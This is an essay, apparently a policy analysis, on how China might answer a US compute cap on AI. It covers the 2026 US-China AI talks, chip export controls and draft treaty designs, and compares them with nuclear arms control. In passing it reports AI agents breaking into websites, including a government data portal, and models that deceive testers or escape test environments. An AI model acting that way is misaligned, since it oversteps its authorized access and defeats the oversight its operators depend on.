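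Amodei wanted to combine this with measures to keep the United States ahead. China analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that under these measures, the United States would block chip sales to China, prevent the theft of model weights and restrict unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Amodei called China an authoritarian country that might abuse AI, but also urged Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on international limits.

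There is a reasonable case for combining a slowdown with chip controls. A company or country that fears being overtaken will not slow down for long, and chip controls make it less likely that a rival can use the pause to catch up. On this view, the United States can be cautious because it is ahead. But this gives China little reason to cooperate, since the arrangement works only if China stays behind. In January 1963 Kennedy told his advisers privately that the test ban talks were mainly meant to delay a Chinese bomb. Amodei, by contrast, argued publicly for keeping China behind, so Beijing could see that this was the aim.

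The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, when Reuters asked about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Its spokesman objected to "threat narratives" and said that confrontation and cut-throat competition would only hinder international governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down. That seems right, since the spokesman did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

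State media were more hostile. A column in *Global Times*, a newspaper the Communist Party controls, called the initiative part of a "cold war" playbook. The column said the American companies wanted to slow China's AI with technological barriers, protect American dominance and shut China out of writing the rules.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article that weekend in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries were using their advantages in AI, and the language of national security, to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The passage quoted in The Insider is about export controls, and Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei published his essay. The article is therefore better evidence of the ministry's existing view of American policy than of its reaction to Amodei, although The Insider presents it as an answer to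 the slowdown call.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to Chen's ministry, was more constructive. It argued that the two countries should first agree on shared terms for the risks, and that American companies should disclose first. The first request is sensible, because an agreement about "loss of control" means little if each side defines it differently. The second would ask more of the American side, since its companies have the most advanced systems and probably the most to disclose. It resembles Gromyko's 1946 demand that the United States move first but is much milder, because a company can describe an accident without giving up its technology.

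### Why China made no counterproposal

In July 1963 the Chinese government responded to the test ban within six days by proposing a detailed disarmament programme. It offered no comparable programme after Amodei's essay, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The simplest explanation for why China made no counterproposal is that no government had asked it for anything, and the United States had made no offer to counter. Amodei runs a company, and Trump rejected the idea of slowing down on the same Monday that the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave its answer.

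The evidence is against a second possibility, that Beijing does not take the danger seriously. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has published a framework that covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from test environments. In it, the committee asks developers to check safety during training. On 1 September, before Amodei's essay, China's internet regulator also warned about advanced models getting around the controlled environments meant to contain them. Chinese officials therefore shared some of Amodei's worries, although companies do not have to follow the framework.

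China's binding rules mainly cover companies that offer AI services to the public. Officials can inspect a service's training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment before launch. But the rules do not give independent evaluators the continuing access to companies during model training that Amodei proposed. If an international agreement required such access and included foreign evaluators, China would have to show its rivals where it was behind and by how much, and the Soviet Union refused a similar exposure in 1946.

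The third possible reason is the chip controls that Amodei attached to his proposal. Zhao thinks that when a safety proposal also protects the American lead, Beijing will probably judge it by its competitive effects as well as its benefits. This reason fits the Chinese reaction best, since the *Global Times* column was mostly about dominance and hardly about whether advanced AI is dangerous. But Amodei offered the evaluators and checkpoints together with the controls, so it is hard to know how Beijing would have reacted to them without the controls.

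Financial pressure could make Chinese companies either more or less willing to slow down. Zhao notes that Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the stock market, and companies that have to show investors growth have a reason to release products quickly. A company that cannot pay for enough computing power may have to postpone training anyway, so it would lose less from a general slowdown.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

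Within two weeks of criticising the calls for a slowdown, the Chinese government agreed to regular talks with the United States about AI risks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations.

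Chinese and American officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They issued no joint statement, and the Chinese delegation used the meeting to object to American restrictions. In 2026 the officials who handled tariffs also handled AI, which made it easier for China to bring up chips alongside safety.

Xi then visited Washington, and he and Trump approved two arrangements. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. It said that China had agreed to use the term, though Xinhua continued to write "AI".

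Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in June 1963, a month before they finished the test ban. The hotline was easy to accept because it did not limit either side's weapons. The AI channel would not limit AI development either, but it could still be useful. OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents entered a Chinese power network in the same way, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was a deliberate attack.

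That depends on details the governments had not announced. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

An idea of what China wanted comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a Chinese state media account that had spoken to people close to the negotiations. It suggested three subjects for November:

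- The governments should agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- They should decide which incidents to report, how fast and in what detail, and what should happen if someone fails to report one.
- They should place AI in a wider exchange in which China takes a full part and more countries can speak.

The second suggestion is more practical than China's nuclear proposals of the 1960s, which included no way to check compliance. A government could still hide an incident, but with an agreed deadline and penalty, it would face worse consequences if another country found out. The third resembles China's position in 1964, when Zhou Enlai wanted every country at the summit. This time, China did not make wider participation a condition for bilateral talks with the United States.

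### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent said in a television interview the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put this in writing. The Chinese account of the meeting says only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, and does not mention any limit on military systems. Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound firmer than it was.

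The promise also partly repeated a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave the rest to machines, or might have to confirm every strike. If approving the operation were enough, a country could claim to respect the limit while its machines chose nearly all the targets.

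A strict version of the understanding, requiring an officer to confirm each strike, would slow both countries' military decisions. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A loose version would change almost nothing, and nobody could check either version from outside. In this respect the understanding resembles the 1998 detargeting agreement, which both presidents could announce without changing much about their forces.

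### The chip rules of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to American AI chips in other countries. Earlier controls had mainly covered chips sent to China, so a Chinese company could get around them by renting the same chips in a foreign data centre and training its model there.

The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, presumably because Washington can supervise them more easily. The rule took effect on 19 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen.

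China's Commerce Ministry objected on 17 November. It said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed and threatened the global chip supply. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* quotes the ministry as saying that China "will take countermeasures" if the United States persists. The ministry also asked for more talks.

Beijing had shown that it could carry out such a threat. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies it had blacklisted. China answered the next month with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Both governments then suspended these measures as part of a trade truce. In 1963 China could only refuse a limit it disliked and make its own proposal, but now it can also hurt the leading country's economy.

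China seems to have held back at first. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), published before a Trump–Xi meeting planned for mid-December, reports that China had extended its suspension of some rare earth controls until January. China's Commerce Ministry was still demanding that Washington end its one-sided restrictions. American officials were warning companies that they could lose assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American export controls. China said the regulations did not target any particular country.

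For Beijing, the chip rule confirmed an older complaint. Four days before Washington announced it, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. American officials would answer that the two policies are consistent, since they want to reduce accidents without helping a rival. Many countries pursue both aims with weapons. The accusation is more persuasive when the same people propose a limit and support the export controls, as Amodei did in his essay.

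Trump was less strict about chips than some of his officials. He told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. This would give China more computing power but still keep it a few years behind, as long as American companies keep improving their chips.

### Who refused global rules

At the Shenzhen summit, the United States, the leader in AI, was the most open in rejecting international limits. Trump told the Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would "control or stifle" it. He said the technology was almost entirely good but needed watching. His administration had already told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected international control of AI.

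Xi's call to keep AI under human control was easier to agree with and committed him to less. A country that is behind risks little by favouring global rules while the leader is blocking them. China was in that position in 1963, when it asked for measures it expected the nuclear powers to refuse. It did sign two general statements on AI, but neither required it to stop anything. It joined the United States and other countries in warning about the dangers of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and it signed a declaration in Paris in February 2025 that the American and British governments refused to sign.

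Trump took a slightly less absolute position on Fox News than in his speech, saying that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. American policy could also change. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in developing advanced AI.

### The November round, and the missing offer

Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment "firmly in command". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the date for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month and proposed that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the round took place as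 planned.

Guo Shan, a researcher quoted by CNA, thought the chance of talks on AI safety had fallen after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing could see officials in Washington fighting one another and did not know whom to talk to. Other analysts expected the talks to survive the scandal, but even they did not expect much from them. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to allow the talks because Trump was confident that the United States was in front.

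No government is publicly known to have proposed a compute cap to China. American officials named incidents, testing, hostile groups and human control as the subjects for the talks in September and November. A cap would have contradicted Trump's stated policy because it would also have limited American companies. Someone may have raised the idea in private, but Beijing has not had to answer it in public.

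China has instead had to answer export controls, which limit its computing power without its consent and leave the United States free to build as much as it likes. It has demanded that Washington lift them, threatened to retaliate and tried to make its own chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licences allow them, because China was building up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

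## How China might answer a cap on computing power

There is no record of China responding to a compute cap, so a forecast has to rely on how latecomers responded to other limits. The table compares the main cases on the same five questions.

| Proposal | What it answered | Who would have given up most | How to check it | Step the proposer took alone | What it did meanwhile, and accepted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
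| Soviet Union, 1946 | The Baruch Plan | The United States, all its bombs within three months | National laws, then limited inspection | None | Built the bomb; accepted a missile freeze in 1972 and inspectors in 1987 |
| China, 1963 | The partial test ban | The United States and the Soviet Union, their arsenals and foreign bases | No method | None | Built the bomb; signed a full test ban in 1996 |
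| China, 1964 | The same treaty, a year on | The United States, its arsenal and its nuclear guarantee to allies | No method | No-first-use pledge | Refused smaller meetings; kept the pledge |
| India, 1988 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | The nuclear powers, all their weapons by 2010 | An international system by 2000 | None, though it had not tested since 1974 | Tested in 1998; later opened its civilian reactors to inspectors |
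| China, 1994 and 2024 | No limit on China itself | The United States, its threat of first use | No method | It had already made the pledge | Enlarged its arsenal; accepted detargeting in 1998 |
| China on AI, 2018–2026 | Mainly US export controls | The United States, its controls and its companies' secrecy | No method in the main proposals | None | Built its own chips and models; accepted talks and an incident channel |

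In every row, the country ahead in the technology would have given up more than the country making the proposal, and the proposer kept building the technology while it talked. The proposers differed in how seriously they took verification. India planned for inspectors from the start and the Soviet Union conceded some inspection under pressure, but China never explained how anyone would check compliance with its nuclear proposals.

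Another difference is that China's nuclear proposals would have narrowed the gap by limiting the leader, while most of its AI proposals would narrow it by helping the latecomer catch up.

All three countries eventually accepted narrower limits. The partial test ban came 17 years after the Soviet plan, and China signed a full test ban 33 years after rejecting the partial one. People who want a compute cap generally think they have much less time.

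### Two designs for a cap

Engineers measure the training of an AI model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose members fear that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, drafted a treaty that limits them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed these rules:

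- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers need approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors monitor it.
- Training below 10²² FLOP is free of controls.
- Anyone with chips more powerful in total than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them at a monitored site.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Governments would also ban research into more efficient training, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. Without that ban, the limits would soon allow dangerous models.

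A small group of unmonitored chips could not quickly break the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach it.

The MIRI draft's main limit would restrict American companies much more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, though it calls both figures speculative. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 500 times the proposed limit and Qwen3-Max about 15 times. Measured by training runs, the draft would therefore already put the two countries on a more equal footing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would give up the American technological lead.

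The cap looks more like a freeze when measured in chips, because companies could keep their chips and continue to run existing models on them. The United States would therefore still be able to run far more AI than China. It would also keep models that nobody else could legally train, much as the nuclear powers kept their test results.

The other design is less specific about numbers. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the United States, China and other countries that can make advanced chips would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The chips would report their use to the agency, which would agree limits with the member governments and could lower them as training became more efficient. Export controls would keep the best chips from countries that did not join. China would want to know whether it could block a lower limit, since otherwise it might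 be bound by terms it had never accepted.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, with bans that start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The threshold determines which developers a ban would restrict. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped a run like Grok 4's but left Alibaba free to train a model six times the size of Qwen3-Max. Beijing could have agreed to that limit without giving up anything it was already doing.

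### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. They also think inspectors could control chips at a known site, if necessary by cutting the power.

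Existing chips are harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the same arithmetic, a site of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The limit of 16 chips is far below what satellites can reliably detect, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and surprise inspections to find clusters between those two sizes.

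Those methods would expose China more than the United States. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power. If China declared its chips honestly, it would reveal which companies had broken American export rules and perhaps how. It would also have to open its chip factories to inspectors, because under the MIRI draft any factory they cannot track must stop production. The Soviet Union faced a similar demand in 1946, when Baruch wanted to survey its uranium before the United States gave up any bombs.

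### The gap in chips and the gap in models

The United States is much further ahead in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 percent, but it covered only the large machines in its dataset.

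The gap in chips is widening. The American share of new computing power was 60 to 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that used Epoch's data. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

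Chinese companies can use more computing power than these shares suggest, because they also rent it abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to the Straits Times article *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The American chip rule of November 2026 threatens that supply.

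Epoch found that the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and never by more than 14 months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

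That percentage comes from Arena, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. If the scores work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56 percent of the time. But voters mostly can't judge the hardest work that models do, so the estimate in months is probably the better guide.

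More recent evidence is mixed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranked third in the world on one widely used index at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026). But Heffernan reports that American and British government testers still found it well behind the newest American models at hacking. President Trump claimed in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

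America's lead in models may be small despite its large lead in chips because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers close half of that gap this way. China's embassy called the accusation against Moonshot unfounded. If the estimate is right, a halt to large training runs in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from.

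### A worked example

Suppose a leader has 75 units of computing power and a latecomer has 15, which are round numbers close to the 2025 shares. The table shows what each rule would do on the day it took effect.

| Rule | Leader has | Latecomer has | Ratio | Gap | Leader loses | Latecomer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Both cut by 50% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 5 to 1 | 30 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
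| Equal ceiling of 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Leader cuts by 50% first | 37.5 | 15 | 2.5 to 1 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Both then cut by 50% | 18.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 to 1 | 11.25 | 56.25 in total | 7.5 in total |
| Ban on all large training runs | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | 60 | No chips, but all its large runs | No chips, but all its large runs |

The leader could present the 50 percent cut as generous, since it would give up five times as many units as the latecomer and the gap would shrink by half. The latecomer would notice that the ratio had not changed, and it might be left with too little computing power to compete. If training a top model takes 10 units, the leader could still train three at once after the cut, while the latecomer could no longer train any.

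A latecomer that cared only about catching up would propose the equal ceiling of 15, or ask the leader to cut first. Neither would require the latecomer to give up any computing power at the start. But an equal ceiling of 15 would stop its growth, a serious drawback for a country that wants AI in its factories and hospitals. China might prefer a common ceiling of 75 and the right to buy enough chips to reach it. The leader would keep the computing power it already had but lose its lead.

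It is harder to tell which country the ban on large training runs would favor. If both had been using a third of their chips for such runs, the leader would have to move 25 units to other work and the latecomer 5. The ban would protect the latecomer from a sudden leap by the leader, but the latecomer would still have worse models and fewer chips to run them on. It would probably accept the ban only if the leader shared its existing models.

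How bad the freeze is for the latecomer depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the world adds another 100 units, divided as new chips have been lately, with 78 going to the leader and 10 to the latecomer. The leader would then have 153 and the latecomer 25, and the gap would have grown from 60 to 128. A latecomer that expected this should welcome a freeze.

China's answer to a freeze would depend partly on whether its leaders believe Epoch's forecast for Huawei or their own companies' plans. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA.

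### What China might ask for instead

Beijing would most likely begin by objecting to export controls, which it attacked in its 2023 initiative and again after the chip rule of November 2026. A cap would strengthen its argument, because if inspectors watched every large group of chips, the United States would have less reason to stop China from buying them. American officials could answer that China might buy the chips, leave the agreement and train whatever it liked. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft has this weakness, because it leaves existing chips intact.

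China could also ask the United States to cut first, as it asked both superpowers to do with their nuclear arsenals in 1982 and 2020. A think tank tied to China's security ministry has already said that American companies should be the first to disclose AI risks. Cutting first would be more dangerous for the United States in AI than in nuclear weapons. In 1964, the United States could have destroyed nine-tenths of its warheads and still had about nine times as many as China, Britain and France combined, though fewer than the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

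China might also ask for a share of the technology in return for accepting a cap, either through free access to the best American models or through computing power from a common pool. In its 2025 action plan, China called for more data centres and open-source cooperation, though mainly on behalf of developing countries. The nearest nuclear precedent is India's acceptance of inspections in exchange for foreign fuel and equipment. Computing power would be easier to offer than models, because a supplier can switch off a data centre but cannot take back a model that people have copied.

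China might try to replace the cap with a ban on particular uses. In 1964 it put a promise about use first, and in 2018 it supported a ban on using a very narrow class of autonomous weapons while keeping the right to develop them. The November understanding about human control of military AI also concerns use. China would give up little by making such a promise, which would not restrict its training runs.

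China is least likely to respond by proposing total prohibition, as it did for nuclear weapons in 1963, because it uses AI widely and sells it abroad. It could still call for a complete ban on something that does not yet exist, such as superintelligence, while keeping all less advanced AI. That would resemble its nuclear position but would stop little of what Chinese companies do today, unless the ban also covered training that might lead to superintelligence.

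Or Beijing might make no counterproposal, as happened after Dario Amodei's essay in September 2026. A formal offer from the American government would be harder to ignore than an essay by a company's chief executive.

### How good the nuclear comparison is

The best evidence for comparing the two cases is that China has made similar complaints in both. In 1963 it accused the nuclear powers of protecting a monopoly, and in 2023 it objected to "technological monopolies" in AI. In 1964 it wanted every country to attend a nuclear summit, and since 2024 it has taken its AI proposals to the United Nations and founded an organization that developing countries can join. These similarities are suggestive, but diplomats reuse old phrases, and large meetings suit China on many subjects because it has more supporters there.

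The comparison is weaker when it comes to how far behind China is. China had no bomb in 1963, but its best AI models today are only months behind the leader's. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. If countries accept limits once they are close to the leader, China may already be close enough to accept a limit on training, though it is still too far behind in chips to welcome a limit on them. But a country that is close may also refuse a limit because it thinks it can win.

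Computing power also grows much faster than nuclear arsenals did. The American stockpile grew by about 5 percent between mid-1963 and mid-1964. The world's AI computing capacity has more than tripled each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If governments spent a year negotiating a freeze, their starting figures would be badly out of date by the end, and both sides would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible before the chips were counted.

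A cap on computing power would be easier to verify than a promise of no first use, which favours agreement. The promise offers almost nothing to inspect, whereas a large data centre is visible from space and draws as much power as a town. China's past silence about inspection may therefore be less relevant to a compute cap than it seems. Its reasons for hiding the size and location of its missiles apply less strongly to commercial data centres, though they would still apply to military ones.

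Unlike nuclear weapons, most AI chips belong to companies. Epoch estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They would lose income under a cap and could lobby against it, so the American government might refuse before China had to answer. Some of the same companies also profit from China, which the American nuclear industry did not do in 1963. Global Times (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon offer Chinese models to their customers, and Nvidia wants to sell China more chips.

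In 1964 China refused every meeting smaller than a world summit, but in 2026 it accepted a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel before Washington had lifted any chip controls. After the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had also agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but did not describe them.

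China's response to the November chip rule supports the same conclusion. China threatened countermeasures, but then extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States. In a Bloomberg report republished by The Straits Times, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the trade truce alive and preventing the AI dispute from spreading. In July 2024, by contrast, China broke off nuclear talks in response to arms sales to Taiwan. The recent restraint may be temporary, because Xi wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027.

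Together, these differences make a sweeping demand for abolition unlikely and some kind of bargain more likely than in 1963. But they do not make China likely to accept a freeze on chips, because the complaint about monopoly would fully apply to a freeze, and China now has minerals and markets to back up that complaint.

### Telling a bargaining position from a refusal

China would probably respond at first with demands too broad to accept, whether or not it wanted an agreement. In 1996 it asked for no-first-use pledges and drastic nuclear cuts along with the test ban, but these were a bargaining position, and it signed the treaty without getting either. American officials reported that in 1965 China demanded that Washington settle the Taiwan question before any disarmament talks. If their report was accurate, that demand was in practice a refusal.

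A few signs would help to tell the two apart:

- A negotiator who wants a deal asks for something the other side can deliver. "Lift the November chip rule" is such a request, while "end technological hegemony" is not.
- Numbers are a good sign. China's demand that the United States and Russia cut their nuclear arsenals first has mostly lacked them.
- It matters whether the counterproposal would limit China too. An offer to stop its own runs above 10²⁵ FLOP if American companies did the same would be serious, because Alibaba appears to have passed that level already.
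- Sending engineers to discuss inspection would mean more than a speech in favour of it.

Domestic rules would also be useful evidence of how China might answer a cap. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an incident channel would work only if both governments first required their own companies to report serious incidents. If Beijing imposed that requirement, it would be building part of what a cap needs. The evidence would be imperfect, since China might want such reports for its own purposes.

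None of these signs would be conclusive. The Soviet Union offered more inspection in November 1946 while it hurried to build a bomb, and a government can discuss details for years to gain time. The best protection against such delay is a deadline or an interim limit that applies during the talks.

### How someone proposing a cap could respond

The proposer could avoid the worst of the problem by limiting the computing power used in each training run. This ceiling would treat both countries alike and would not fix their present shares of the world's chips. The leader would still have more chips for running models, but it would be harder for China to call such a ceiling a monopoly than to say the same of a freeze.

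Washington could also let China buy advanced chips for sites that inspectors monitor, and cut off the supply if China expelled the inspectors. Access to chips is China's main demand, so the offer would give it a reason to accept verification. Critics would say that this strengthens a rival, and they would be partly right, because even monitored chips can be useful to an army. The United States would have to decide whether it feared Chinese competition more than uncontrolled AI. Trump gave a fairly clear answer in September, when he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China.

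China's answer would also depend on how the offer was made. Zhou Enlai complained in 1964 that the test ban powers had presented their treaty to everyone else as an accomplished fact. A seat on the governing council, as in the MIRI draft, would meet part of that complaint, but only if China joined the talks before the Americans had set the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures to build confidence and make AI work more transparent. A Chinese state media account has proposed something similar, with deadlines for reporting incidents. The danger is that governments may never go beyond these early steps. Some experts whom Scher and colleagues cite expect AI to automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, which would leave little time for a slow approach.

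If a sweeping counterproposal arrives, the side that made the original proposal can ask for only the part it likes. In August 1963, when the Chinese ambassador handed over a draft on nuclear-free zones, the American ambassador answered with a general point about verification. He could have asked whether China would accept the full test ban from its July programme without the rest. Judging by the *People's Daily* in November 1964, China would have refused, but Washington would have learned that fifteen months sooner.
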